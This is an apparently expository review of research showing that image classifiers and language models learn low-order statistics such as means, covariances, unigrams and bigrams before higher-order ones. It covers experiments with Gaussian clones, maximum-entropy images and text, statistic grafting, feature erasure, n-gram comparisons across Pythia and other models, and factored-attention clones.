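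Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to test whether random initial weights caused the sequence. A sum of many pixels with random weights is close to Gaussian whatever the images look like, so an untrained first layer may hide higher-order statistics from the rest of the network. The pretrained network's weights were large and strongly correlated, yet it went through the same sequence, only faster.

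The results on CIFAR-100 were less clear. The two-layer network and LeNet initially matched their counterparts trained on a Gaussian clone, but the deeper networks diverged from theirs very early. This could be a real exception, or the clone could be poor. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images for each of its 100 classes, and each colour channel of an image has 1,024 pixels, so a covariance matrix computed directly from 500 images has no variance in more than half of the possible directions. Refinetti and colleagues left the question open until someone builds better clones.

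### Testing on images with only low-order statistics

Training a network on a clone gives only indirect evidence about a network trained on the original data, because two networks can have the same accuracy for different reasons. In 2024, Belrose and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks in the ordinary way and testing their checkpoints on maximum-entropy images. They used five sizes each of two modern architectures, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the attention-based Swin Transformer V2.

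They made four kinds of test image for each class:

- First order: each pixel value comes from that pixel's distribution within the class, independently of the other pixels.
- Second order: samples from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the class.
- Second order with limits: the same mean and covariance, but with every pixel value in the valid range.
- Third order with limits: the third-order statistics match as well.

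Without these limits, a Gaussian can produce pixels darker than black or brighter than white, which a network could easily learn to treat as unusual. No formula is known for sampling within the limits, so Belrose and colleagues started from a finite set of images and adjusted them all by gradient descent until their statistics matched the target, while keeping an estimate of their entropy as high as possible. For their largest images, this took about a minute at second order and 36 hours at third order.

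On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first-order images peaked early and then fell. Accuracy on the Gaussian images peaked later and higher, and accuracy on the second-order images with limits peaked later still. The conjecture predicts this sequence, which barely depended on network size.

Early in training, some networks classified the first-order images, which are just coloured noise, more accurately than real ones. This is probably because a network that uses only the class means classifies images more accurately when their pixels are independent, as in the first-order images, than when they are correlated, as in real images. Suppose each image has 100 Gaussian pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. A classifier that uses the sign of the pixels' sum is right 84% of the time if the pixels are independent. If every pair of pixels has a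 correlation of 0.1, the sum varies much more from image to image, and the accuracy drops to 62%.

The later fall in accuracy is harder to interpret than the rise. If a network correctly classifies noise that shares only a class's mean and covariance, those statistics must be enough for it to identify the class. Its later failure on such noise shows that they are no longer enough, but it may still use them in real photographs. The artificial images are far from anything in the training set, so the network's predictions on them may not tell us much about how it handles normal images. In many cases the accuracy fell below 10%. A network that had stopped responding to the low-order statistics would score 10%, so these networks were probably still responding to them but associating them with the wrong classes.

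MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothes, show little of this rise and fall. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the datasets. Artificial MNIST digits with the same means and covariances as the real ones are clearly recognisable, whereas the CIFAR-10 equivalents look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs. The artificial digits still contain most of the higher-order features that a network learns from real digits, so the network should not start misclassifying them.

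That makes MNIST poorly suited to studying the move beyond second order, but convenient for studying what happens before it. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. At each checkpoint, they calculated the linear and quadratic functions that best approximated the network, assuming that the inputs came from a Gaussian mixture. The linear approximation began to get sharply worse between steps 500 and 1,000 and continued to worsen until around step 4,000, while the quality of the quadratic approximation stayed about the same. They take this as the point where the network starts to exploit second-order statistics. The evidence is indirect because it concerns the form of the network's function, not which statistics of the data the function depends on. Fisher's discriminant, for example, is linear but depends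 on the covariance.

Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of photographed digits, was a different kind of exception, because no network did better than chance on its first-order images. Belrose and colleagues suspect that the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary too much for the average image to be useful. For example, if half of the 3s are light on dark and half are dark on light, their average contains no visible 3, although pairs of pixels still reveal the shape. The sequence in which a network learns depends on which orders carry information about the classes, and on SVHN the first order seems to carry very little.

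Later work has repeated the comparison with Gaussian test data in other settings, including the diffusion models of Bardone and colleagues. In *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) built a generator with adjustable higher cumulants and trained a two-layer network to distinguish its samples from Gaussian noise. The network first relied on the mean and covariance and later on the higher cumulants. They got the same result after fitting the generator to the T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST. This is a useful check with well-controlled data, but a small one, because the network saw generated T-shirts instead of real ones and only had to distinguish them from noise.

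### Grafting statistics from one class onto another

If a network relies on low-order statistics, then editing a photograph of a ship to have the mean and covariance of the frog class should make the network classify it as a frog. Belrose and colleagues tested this on real photographs, separately from the maximum-entropy images.

Many different edits can give a set of images a chosen mean and covariance. Belrose and colleagues wanted the edit that changed the images least, measured by the average squared distance between each image and its edited version. Finding it is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least change.

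For a single pixel the solution is simple. Suppose it has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1 in the source class, and mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2 in the target class. A value of 0.5 is one standard deviation above the source mean, so it becomes 0.8, one standard deviation above the target mean. For whole images, let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the source class, and μ′ and Σ′ those of the target class. The map is

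T(x) = A(x − μ) + μ′, with A = R⁻¹ (R Σ′ R)^(1/2) R⁻¹,

where R is the square root of Σ, the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. In words, the map subtracts the source mean, stretches or squeezes the image along certain directions until the covariance is right, and adds the target mean. With one pixel, A is just the ratio of the two standard deviations. The edited images have exactly the target mean and covariance even if neither class is Gaussian, and no other map achieves this at a lower cost.

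Belrose and colleagues also used a gentler edit that mainly affects first-order statistics. It replaces each pixel value with the value of the same rank in the target class, so a pixel brighter than 80% of the source class becomes brighter than 80% of the target class. When they applied it to a photograph of a Pekinese dog, with goldfish as the target class, the grass became slightly darker and the fur reddish, but the picture still obviously showed a dog.

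They then counted how often each network assigned an edited image to the target class. Early in training, every network did so for well over 10% of the images. If the edit had no effect, the share should be well below 10%, because the network would recognise the source class. With the gentler edit, the share peaked after about 500 steps. With the full edit of mean and covariance, ConvNeXt assigned more than 40% of the images to the target class after 1,024 steps. Later in training, the networks became much less sensitive to the edits.

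A score of 40% means that the network did not classify most of the edited images as the target class. Even when the score peaked, then, the network was already using other information or was using the low-order statistics imperfectly. A linear map that changes the covariance also changes the higher cumulants, because it transforms the whole image. However, it doesn't generally give them the values of the target class, so this side effect can't easily explain why the networks chose that class.

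These step counts can't be compared directly with the 50 steps in the clone experiment. The 50 steps mark when a network began to benefit from higher-order statistics, while the grafting scores show when it relied most on low-order ones. Belrose and colleagues also used a different optimiser and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, so the rate was still below its maximum when the scores peaked.

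For textures, Ricci and colleagues use a related edit, phase swapping, that separates the orders more cleanly. In their illustration, an image with the phases of a bird photograph and the amplitudes of a snake photograph looks to us like a noisy bird. Their texture classifier, however, initially classified textures by their amplitudes.

### Removing low-order differences before training

If networks learn from low-order statistics first, removing those statistics should slow learning. Quirke and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* by editing the training images so that low-order statistics no longer distinguished the classes. They measured the difficulty of learning by the area under the curve of validation loss against the number of training examples, so a network that needs more examples gets a higher score.

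One method, LEACE, gives all classes the same mean while changing the images as little as possible. It made learning harder for every architecture and dataset tested, and making the networks wider or deeper hardly changed the effect. Class means therefore help networks learn, and larger networks didn't make up for their absence by going straight to higher-order statistics.

Removing second-order differences between classes gave mixed results. Quirke and Belrose derived a method, QLEACE, that gives all classes the same mean and covariance. It usually slowed simple feedforward networks more than LEACE did. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt and Swin also learned more slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped suddenly and ended up lower than that of networks trained on the original images.

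They attribute this to the method leaking the labels. QLEACE must apply a different linear map to each class. The valid pixel values of the original images form a box, and each map skews this box into a different shape. The means and covariances no longer distinguish the classes, but the shapes do, and a powerful enough network can learn to recognise them. (The grafting test doesn't have this problem, because its networks never train on edited images.) The failure fits the conjecture rather well, since the leaked information was of higher order and the networks took many passes to learn it.

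Quirke and Belrose also tried two methods that don't leak labels in this way. One applies the same transformation to every image but leaves some second-order differences. The other adjusts the images by gradient descent until almost none remain. On some datasets, convolutional networks learned faster from these images than from images with only the means equalised, as if the edits were data augmentation (training on varied copies of images to improve learning). The results support the view that first-order statistics matter but don't settle whether second-order ones do, because every available way of removing second-order differences also changes something else.

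### Larger images

Nearly all of these experiments use 32×32-pixel images. Belrose and colleagues also built CIFARNet, a dataset of 200,000 64×64-pixel images with classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. The curves were similar, but the highest accuracies on second-order images were somewhat lower. Belrose and colleagues suggest that networks may start using higher-order statistics sooner when images are larger. If so, the period in which means and covariances are enough could be even shorter for images of normal size.

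Their methods don't extend easily to such images. The memory needed for the Gaussian map grows with the fourth power of the image's width, and the computing time with the sixth. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values, so one covariance matrix would have about 23 billion entries and take up about 90 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The clone experiment would need a separate generative model for each of the 1,000 classes.

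Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, got around this by examining the networks' filters instead of building artificial images. They trained three deep convolutional networks on ImageNet and recorded how strongly each first-layer filter responded to small patches of the photographs. They measured the excess kurtosis of these responses, a fourth-order statistic that is zero for a Gaussian and positive when extreme values are unusually common. The excess kurtosis was close to zero at first, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. In AlexNet, one of the three networks, the filters became detectors for edges at particular positions and angles during the same period.

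This is the best evidence that something similar happens on ImageNet, but it doesn't show which statistics the networks used to classify images. Random filters give nearly Gaussian responses to almost any image, so the low starting value doesn't show that the networks were using covariances at the time. The later rise also doesn't show how much the final classification depended on the non-Gaussian responses. To find out, someone would have to change the statistics of full-size images and see whether the networks' classifications change, as Belrose and colleagues did with small images.

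## Unigrams, bigrams and longer n-grams in language-model pretraining

Testing language models for low-order statistics takes less preparation than testing image classifiers, because researchers only have to count the n-grams in a corpus to build an n-gram model. They can then compare its predictions with a network's at every checkpoint from pretraining, the long first part of training in which a language model learns to predict the tokens of a large corpus. Some researchers compare the two sets of predictions on real text, while others generate text with the n-gram model and measure how well the network predicts it.

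### The first comparisons

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four language models of 37 to 109 million parameters on books and Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 and BERT were transformers, and the other two were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary of it forward. GPT-2 and one LSTM predicted the next token from the text before it, while BERT and the other LSTM filled in hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

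At about 200 points in training, Chang and Bergen measured each model's surprisal on 611 words that young children learn. Surprisal is the loss on a single token, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. An untrained model gives equal probability to some 30,000 tokens, so every word starts with a surprisal of 14.9 bits. For many words, the surprisal then moved towards the value implied by the word's overall frequency in the corpus, even when that value was worse than chance, as it was for "lollipop". (A word that makes up one in a million tokens has a surprisal of 19.9 bits under a unigram model.) The average loss still falls, because frequent words make up most of the text.

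They also used the KL divergence to compare the models' full predicted distributions with the unigram frequencies. In all four models, this divergence fell early in training and then rose again. The divergence from the bigram distribution also fell and then rose, but it reached its minimum later.

The bigram curve needs careful reading, because it was already falling while the models were learning unigrams. Chang and Bergen attribute most of this early fall to the overlap between the two distributions. A frequent word is a fairly good guess after almost any word, so learning the unigram frequencies brings a model closer to the bigram ones as well. The two-letter language from the first section shows how large the effect can be:

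| What the network predicts | Divergence from unigram model (bits) | Divergence from bigram model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 guess | 0.189 | 0.428 |
| Unigram frequencies | 0 | 0.239 |
| Bigram frequencies | 0.255 | 0 |

When a network moves from the first row to the second, its bigram divergence falls by almost half, even though it has learned nothing about pairs of letters. Only a fall below 0.239 would show that it had learned something about pairs. In Chang and Bergen's corpus, the corresponding value was 3.86 bits for left-to-right models and 5.88 bits for the others. The models' bigram divergences fell to roughly these values during the unigram phase, then kept falling while their unigram divergences rose, which overlap can't explain.

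The result is more surprising for the transformers than for the LSTMs, which read tokens in sequence. The positional information in GPT-2 and BERT started out random, so nothing in their architecture favoured neighbouring tokens.

### Grammar tests and longer n-grams

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) compared the mistakes of neural networks with those of n-gram models. It used BLiMP, a test of 67 grammatical phenomena with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each. One sentence in each pair contains an error, and a model gets the pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Random guessing would get half the pairs right on average. A unigram model got every pair right for seven phenomena and every pair wrong for eight others. Early in training, a small GPT-2 also got every pair wrong for three of those eight,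 but it did well on four of the other five from the start.

During training, the pattern of the network's successes and failures quickly became less like the unigram model's. From some point onwards, it resembled the bigram model's more than that of any other n-gram model. Early in training, however, two networks that ignored word order matched it more closely than any of the n-gram models did. One averaged over all the preceding words and the other over the last five. At first, then, which words had come before mattered more than their order, so the network may have been using pairs of words some distance apart as well as adjacent ones.

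In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 five times, saved 222 checkpoints per run, and recorded the surprisal of a million tokens in unseen text. GPT-2's surprisals correlated most strongly with the unigram model's at around step 1,000. Their correlations with the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models' surprisals peaked later, in that order.

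The text these models generated changed in a similar way. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". Chang and colleagues generated this text with a setting that strongly favours the most likely tokens, so it exaggerates how repetitive the underlying predictions were. It still shows that the most likely continuation hardly depended on the prompt early in training.

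### Pythia on text generated from n-grams

In 2024, Belrose and colleagues tested language models on maximum-entropy text, as they had tested classifiers on maximum-entropy images. They used Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which the research group EleutherAI had released with checkpoints from throughout training. They counted the unigrams and bigrams in Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, and sampled text from the resulting n-gram models. For trigrams and 4-grams, they used part of the corpus.

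Unigram text is a random sequence of tokens with the corpus's overall frequencies. Its entropy is 2.89 bits per byte, and a network that has learned only token frequencies can come close to this loss. A network that has also learned which words belong together does worse, because it gives "States" a high probability after "United", but "States" rarely follows in unigram text. Bigram text has an entropy of 2.04 bits per byte.

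The loss on unigram and bigram text fell steeply to a minimum between steps 64 and 256. The minimum for unigram text came first and was shallower. By then Pythia had read between about 130 and 540 million tokens, less than 0.2% of its full training run. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, as the conjecture predicts for a network that has begun to rely on higher-order statistics. The loss on trigram text levelled off at about the same time, and neither it nor the loss on 4-gram text rose.

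After step 2¹⁰, the losses on unigram and bigram text fell again, which did not happen with the image classifiers. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, meaning that the model adjusts its predictions to the preceding text. If a passage has been random so far, the model can assign less probability to words that would continue a real sentence.

If this explanation is right, the loss should be lower towards the end of a generated sequence, where the model has more evidence about the kind of text it is processing. Belrose and colleagues checked this for the largest Pythia model at six checkpoints. At the early checkpoints, the loss was the same at every position. On unigram text, the loss had begun to decline along the sequence by step 1,000, and the decline was steeper at checkpoints after step 8,000. On bigram text, the decline appeared only after step 8,000.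 On both kinds of text, the loss first rose over the opening tokens, which makes sense because a single token of unigram text looks just like the start of a real document, as do two tokens of bigram text.

Belrose and colleagues call this evidence correlational. The timing fits only loosely for bigram text, because the average loss starts falling several thousand steps before the effect of position becomes visible. Six checkpoints are too few to date either change precisely. A stronger test would be to disable the parts of the network that do in-context learning and check whether the second fall in loss disappears.

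It is also unclear whether the model uses in-context statistics during the second fall, or recognises the kind of text and returns to stored statistics. For bigram text, in-context counts alone would help little, because each sequence has only 2,048 adjacent pairs, far too few to estimate how often each token follows every other token. The model has therefore probably kept its stored bigram frequencies, even though it no longer relies on them alone on ordinary text.

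In the smaller models, the loss on generated text rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that small models partly forget the low-order statistics as they learn more complicated features, while large models have enough capacity for both.

Two checks make it less likely that the curves are an accident of the training set-up. The first compared runs with different random seeds, ten each for the 14-, 70- and 160-million-parameter models and five for the 410-million one, and found nearly identical curves. The second tested the effect of warmup. Like most language models, Pythia starts training with a period in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, gradually increases. This could produce apparent stages by itself. Belrose and colleagues retrained the two smallest of these models with a warmup of 14,300 steps, a tenth of the full run, and the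 curves did not consistently change shape. Nobody has repeated this check on the larger Pythia models, which would take far more compute to retrain.

### Other architectures and a wider range of sizes

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint of each run separately. These include all the Pythia sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two sizes of GPT-2 trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

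To test whether the sequence is specific to transformers, they also trained 18 models of their own, including six small Pythia-style transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV compress the text they have read into a running state instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. All three architectures received the same text in the same order for 4,000 steps, or about two billion tokens.

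Michaelov and colleagues tested the networks on words in sentences from the web, with about 78,000 words in the main set. None of the sentences occurred in the networks' training corpora. For each word, they compared the network's log-probability with those from n-gram models for n = 1 to 5.

In every family of models, the correlation with the unigram model peaked first, followed by the bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram models. The decline after each peak was larger in larger models. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the 18 new models correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, even across architectures. The sequence therefore doesn't depend on attention, at least in models of this size.

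The timing was less regular. Larger Pythia models generally went through the sequence earlier, but the smaller GPT-2 model went through it before the larger one. The number of tokens processed doesn't explain the differences either. The models trained on OpenWebText processed about half a million tokens per step, compared with two million for Pythia, and still tended to need fewer steps.

### What the 98% figure covers

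These correlations have the same overlap problem as Chang and Bergen's divergences, since a word with a high 5-gram probability tends to be a frequent word. Michaelov and colleagues dealt with this in a second experiment. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the network's log-probability for each word as a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the word's unigram log-probability;
- its 5-gram log-probability;
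- its semantic similarity to the words before it in the sentence.

The similarity is calculated from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The weight on each quantity shows how much that quantity contributes when the other two are held fixed.

At first, the weight on unigram probability rose steeply from about zero, and the weight on similarity rose with it. The weight on 5-gram probability dipped slightly below zero, so any early increase in the raw correlation with 5-grams must have come from word frequency. In a second phase, the unigram weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose sharply, and in a third both levelled off.

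The paper's abstract reports that these three quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level behaviour. That figure comes from the point in training when unigram frequency had the most influence, where the regression explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then dropped steeply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and kept declining in larger ones, but never fell below 50%.

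Suppose a network's log-probabilities vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 4 bits. If the regression explains 98% of the variance, its typical error is about 0.6 bits, or a factor of 1.5 in probability. If it explains 50%, the typical error is 2.8 bits, or a factor of seven. The regression therefore describes the network almost completely early in training but leaves out a great deal later. By then, the largest Pythia models had begun to do better than the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so they had presumably learned something that word frequency, 5-grams and similarity don't capture.

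The correlation also uses only the word that actually came next in each sentence, and it measures how closely the points follow a straight line. A network whose surprisal for every word was half the unigram surprisal plus three bits would correlate perfectly with the unigram model, but its predictions would be quite different.

Even late in training, the models gave frequent words higher probabilities than the 5-gram model alone would predict. Smaller models kept more weight on unigram probability, while larger models put more on 5-grams. Michaelov and colleagues interpret this as a lasting bias towards low-order statistics, which is stronger in small models perhaps because they have less capacity.

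Some of this apparent bias may be good prediction. If a four-word phrase occurs twice in the corpus and the same word follows it both times, the 5-gram model gives that word a probability of 1. Two examples are weak evidence, so a better model would shift some probability towards words that are common in general. A network that did this would also have a positive weight on unigram probability, without overestimating how likely frequent words are to come next.

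Other evidence suggests that networks retain word frequencies. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that a single direction in a network's internal vectors encodes the unigram distribution. In Pythia, this direction appeared within a few thousand steps of training. It was present in the fully trained versions of Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

The early rise of semantic similarity complicates the idea that models progress from unigrams to bigrams and beyond. The measure compares a word with all the earlier words in the sentence, and embeddings reflect which words tend to occur near each other, so it is closer to a longer-range second-order statistic than to a long n-gram. Its early rise, like the grammar results of Choshen and colleagues, hints that models learn loose associations between distant words very early, possibly alongside adjacent bigrams. The n-gram models in these studies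 can't test this because they cover only consecutive words.

### Resembling an n-gram model and using n-gram statistics

A network's predictions can resemble those of an n-gram model even if it computes them differently. Both predict the same text, so any network that improves will come to agree with a bigram model to some extent. Similarly, Chang and colleagues point out that a model can assign a token the same surprisal at two checkpoints for different reasons. For example, it might rely on the token's frequency at the first checkpoint and on the meaning of the sentence at the second.

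Chang and Bergen argue that the unigram phase can't be explained merely by the models and the unigram distribution both fitting the text, because the models later move away from that distribution while continuing to improve. The same pattern can arise without a unigram phase, however, which weakens the argument. A network could learn the two-letter language without learning the orders in sequence, by moving in a straight line from 50/50 guesses to the correct bigram probabilities. Halfway there, it would predict A with probability 0.7 after an A and 0.4 after a B. Its divergence from the unigram model would start at 0.19 bits, fall to 0.10 at the halfway point and end at 0.25, even though the network was never a unigram model. Its loss on unigram text would also fall and then rise, from 1.00 to 0.91 to 1.07 bits.

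The two cases differ in how close the network gets to unigram predictions. A network that passed through a true unigram phase would reach the minimum loss of 0.81 bits on unigram text, but the imaginary network's loss stays well above that. Real networks come close by several measures. The regression explains at least 86% of the variance at the unigram peak, and nearly all of that comes from word frequency. The predictions for "lollipop" became worse than chance, which shouldn't happen to a network that moves steadily towards the right answer in every context. The grammar test gives weaker support, since the small GPT-2 at first shared only three of the unigram model's eight complete failures. Together, these results make a strong case that language models briefly predict from token frequencies.

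The evidence for a bigram phase is good but less direct, consisting mainly of the continued fall in bigram divergence after the unigram phase and the later trough on bigram text. Research on bigram subnetworks instead looks for the parts of a transformer that produce bigram predictions. For images, Belrose and colleagues also gave one class the statistics of another and watched the network's answers change. They did not run an equivalent experiment on text, which might involve changing which words follow which in otherwise normal sentences.

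For trigrams and longer n-grams, the evidence is mostly the order in which the raw correlations peak, and the overlap problem is worse. Michaelov and colleagues included only unigrams and 5-grams in their regression, so it can't separate the effects of trigrams from those of 4-grams. Their 5-gram probabilities also include lower-order ones, because when a five-word sequence never occurs in the corpus, the method drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by 0.4, repeating this until it finds a sequence that occurs. For unusual sentences, the "5-gram" probability may therefore be a discounted bigram or unigram probability.

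It would be better to subtract what the lower order already implies, as a cumulant does. For probabilities, the natural measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the log-probability of a word given its context minus its log-probability overall. In the two-letter language, the log-probability of an A after another A is −0.15. The unigram part is −0.42, so the PMI is 0.26 (with rounding). *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained probes, simple models that read a value from a network's internal vectors, to predict both the full log-probabilities and the PMI. The unigram log-probability was the easiest to read. The PMI targets were much harder to read than the full bigram and trigram log-probabilities, especially for trigrams. A probe that finds a trigram probability inside a network may therefore be finding mostly the word's overall frequency,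 which is part of that probability.

Even a clean sequence of n-gram peaks would not separate order from range. That requires other methods, such as clones that limit how many tokens interact. The peaks also cannot explain stage boundaries by themselves. The three phases in Michaelov and colleagues' regression are defined by changes in the weights on n-gram probabilities, so explaining those phases by n-gram learning would be circular. For a fair test, researchers would need to find a boundary by other means, for example in the loss landscape, and then check a bigram score at that boundary.

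### Newer models

The 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia (2023) still appears to be the largest model for which researchers have published full n-gram curves. The main obstacle to publishing them for newer models is a lack of early checkpoints. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which compares the training of the newer OLMo-2 and SmolLM2 families using contexts of up to four tokens, notes that pretraining checkpoints are relatively rare and that SmolLM2's begin comparatively late. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used a special set of early checkpoints for the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, but even these are 1,000 steps apart. With that spacing, both troughs in Pythia's curves and most of the rise that follows would fall between the first two checkpoints.

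Studies with other measures nevertheless find a similar sequence. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measured how much context a model needs to reach 90% of its full-context performance on each token. Models first learned tokens that need little context, and the average learning time rose steadily with the amount of context needed, up to the group that needs more than 256 tokens. This is mainly evidence about the range of dependencies, because a token that needs a long context may depend on just one distant word.

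Corpus counts can also help predict when a model will learn a fact. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) calculated how strongly unigram, bigram and trigram counts favour the correct answer to a factual question over the alternatives. Together, these three values predicted how the answers of Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters would change during training. In the two smaller models, the best-fitting weights shifted from unigrams to bigrams and trigrams during training. The study calculated the counts before looking at the models, so this is a prediction rather than a description after the fact. The evidence again comes from Pythia, however.

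*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) is the closest thing to a test on a newer model. It examines questions about which of two things is larger, such as which of two states has more people. Early in training, models tend to answer according to how frequent the names are. Part of this phase might already be over by the first public OLMo-2 checkpoint, at about three billion tokens, so the researchers retrained the one-billion-parameter version from random weights for 1,000 steps and tested it every 200. On seven of the nine kinds of question, its answers followed frequency at step 200 and still did at step 1,000. On the other two, state populations and box-office takings, they followed the actual values. This newer model therefore also has a frequency phase, but choosing between two names is a much narrower test than predicting every token, and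 it can't show whether a bigram phase came next.

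## Interactions among many tokens and over longer distances

Counting n-grams stops working at high order because almost every long sequence of tokens is new. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10¹² trigrams and 10³⁶ sequences of nine tokens. Most nine-token sequences in a corpus occur only once, so text generated by a 9-gram model mostly copies the corpus. N-grams also cover only consecutive tokens. A text of 128 tokens contains 126 runs of three consecutive tokens, but 341,376 possible sets of three positions.

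In 2024, Rende and colleagues avoided counting by building a transformer that can represent interactions among only a limited number of tokens. They trained it on real text and used it to generate clones of that text. They then trained ordinary transformers on the real text and tested them on the clones.

### Limiting the order

An interaction is a term in a formula for the probability of a whole text. In a pairwise model, every pair of tokens has a score that depends on the two tokens and their positions, and the probability of the text is proportional to the exponential of the sum of these scores. A three-body model also includes scores for triples of tokens, which no sum of pair scores can reproduce.

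The most random distribution with given statistics up to order k has this form, with interactions among at most k tokens, so such clones are the counterpart of the maximum-entropy images. Their cumulants above order k need not be zero. For example, the two-letter chain from the first section has only pairwise interactions, but the third cumulant of three consecutive letters is about −0.034, a value determined entirely by the frequencies of letters and adjacent pairs.

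The building block of the clone models is factored attention. In ordinary attention, the weight that one position gives another depends on the tokens there. In factored attention, the weight is a number Aᵢⱼ for each pair of positions, which the model learns during training and then applies to every text. To predict a hidden token at position i, a single layer gives each candidate token α the score

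Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V(α, sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the token at position j and V is a learned table of how well two tokens go together. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. Each visible token adds to the score independently of the others, so one layer can represent only pairwise interactions.

Rende and colleagues represented interactions among three tokens by stacking two layers and squaring the output of the first. If two tokens contribute a and b to a sum, its square is a² + 2ab + b², and the term 2ab depends on both tokens, which makes three with the hidden token. A skip connection carries the original tokens past the first layer, so the network can still represent pairwise interactions. Every further layer adds another squaring and doubles the number of visible tokens that can enter a single term. The highest order with n layers is therefore 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, which gives 3, 9 and 33 for two, four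 and six layers.

These are upper limits, and the clones also differ in other ways. Each layer has only one table V, so it must apply the same token preferences at every distance, varying only their strength. A deeper model is more flexible and may reproduce even the pairwise statistics better. The models for real text also rescale the activations to keep training stable. The scaling factor depends on many tokens at once, so the limit on order is no longer exact.

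### Four-token interactions in artificial data

Rende and colleagues first tested factored attention on 25,600 artificial sequences of 20 tokens, drawn from a distribution in which tokens interacted only in groups of four. Unlike the XOR triples in the first section, these interactions also affect lower-order statistics, so a pairwise model can predict some of the structure. To measure how much, they fitted models with only two-body or only three-body interactions and recorded their final losses.

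A network with one factored layer ended at the best two-body loss, and one with two layers ended at the best three-body loss. A network with three layers reached the lowest possible loss after plateaus at the best two-body loss and the best three-body loss.

The layers of this network started to change one after another, from last to first. The last layer started to change as the network approached the two-body plateau, the middle layer before the three-body plateau, and the first layer only near the end of training. Gradient descent could update all three layers throughout.

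The reference losses came from separately fitted models, so the match between plateaus and orders is not circular. But both the data and the network were designed to separate the orders, so such clear boundaries are more likely here than in ordinary training.

### Why the first layer waits

To explain this sequence, Rende and colleagues analysed gradient flow in a two-layer network whose tokens are single numbers. The simplest case has one visible number x and one hidden number z, both with mean zero. The network predicts z as

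ax + a(bx)²,

where b is the weight in the first layer and a the weight in the second. The term ax comes from the skip connection.

The prediction depends on the weight b only through b², so the gradient with respect to b contains a factor of b. If b starts at zero, it stays there, while a can still change. The weight a converges to the value that gives the best linear prediction of z, which depends only on the covariances. With many visible tokens, the last layer likewise learns the solution of a linear regression.

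If b is small but not zero, its average rate of change is proportional to

ab(E[zx²] − aE[x³]),

plus a much smaller term. Both averages in the brackets are third-order moments. For Gaussian data with mean zero they vanish, and only the smaller term remains, which pushes b back towards zero. This makes sense, because on such data the squared term cannot improve the prediction and just adds a²b⁴E[x⁴] to the average squared error. Rende and colleagues show that the same holds for any number of tokens: with an arbitrarily small penalty on large weights, zero is the only stable value for the first layer.

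Other data can have a nonzero third moment E[zx²]. The weight b can then grow exponentially, but if it starts small, it takes time to become large. Suppose that x is Gaussian with variance 1, and z is 0.5x + 0.3(x² − 1) plus noise. If a starts at 0 and b at 0.01, then by the time b reaches 0.1, a has covered 99% of the distance to 0.5. The coefficient of the squared term, ab², is only 0.005. The network has therefore almost finished learning the second-order statistics before the third-order ones noticeably affect its output.

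Rende and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is simplified and doesn't predict how long each order takes to learn. The last-to-first sequence relies on the skip connection, which gives the last layer direct access to the tokens. Ordinary transformers have skip connections too, but their other components can represent high-order interactions within a single layer, so their layers need not learn in this sequence.

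### Making clones of real text

Rende and colleagues used two collections of text for their main experiments. TinyStories contains simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers split these stories into sequences of 128 tokens, using a vocabulary of 10,000. They split WikiText-103, which comes from Wikipedia, into sequences of 64 tokens, using a vocabulary of only 500, so most tokens were fragments of words. Like BERT, the factored models learned to fill in hidden tokens, a task called masked language modelling.

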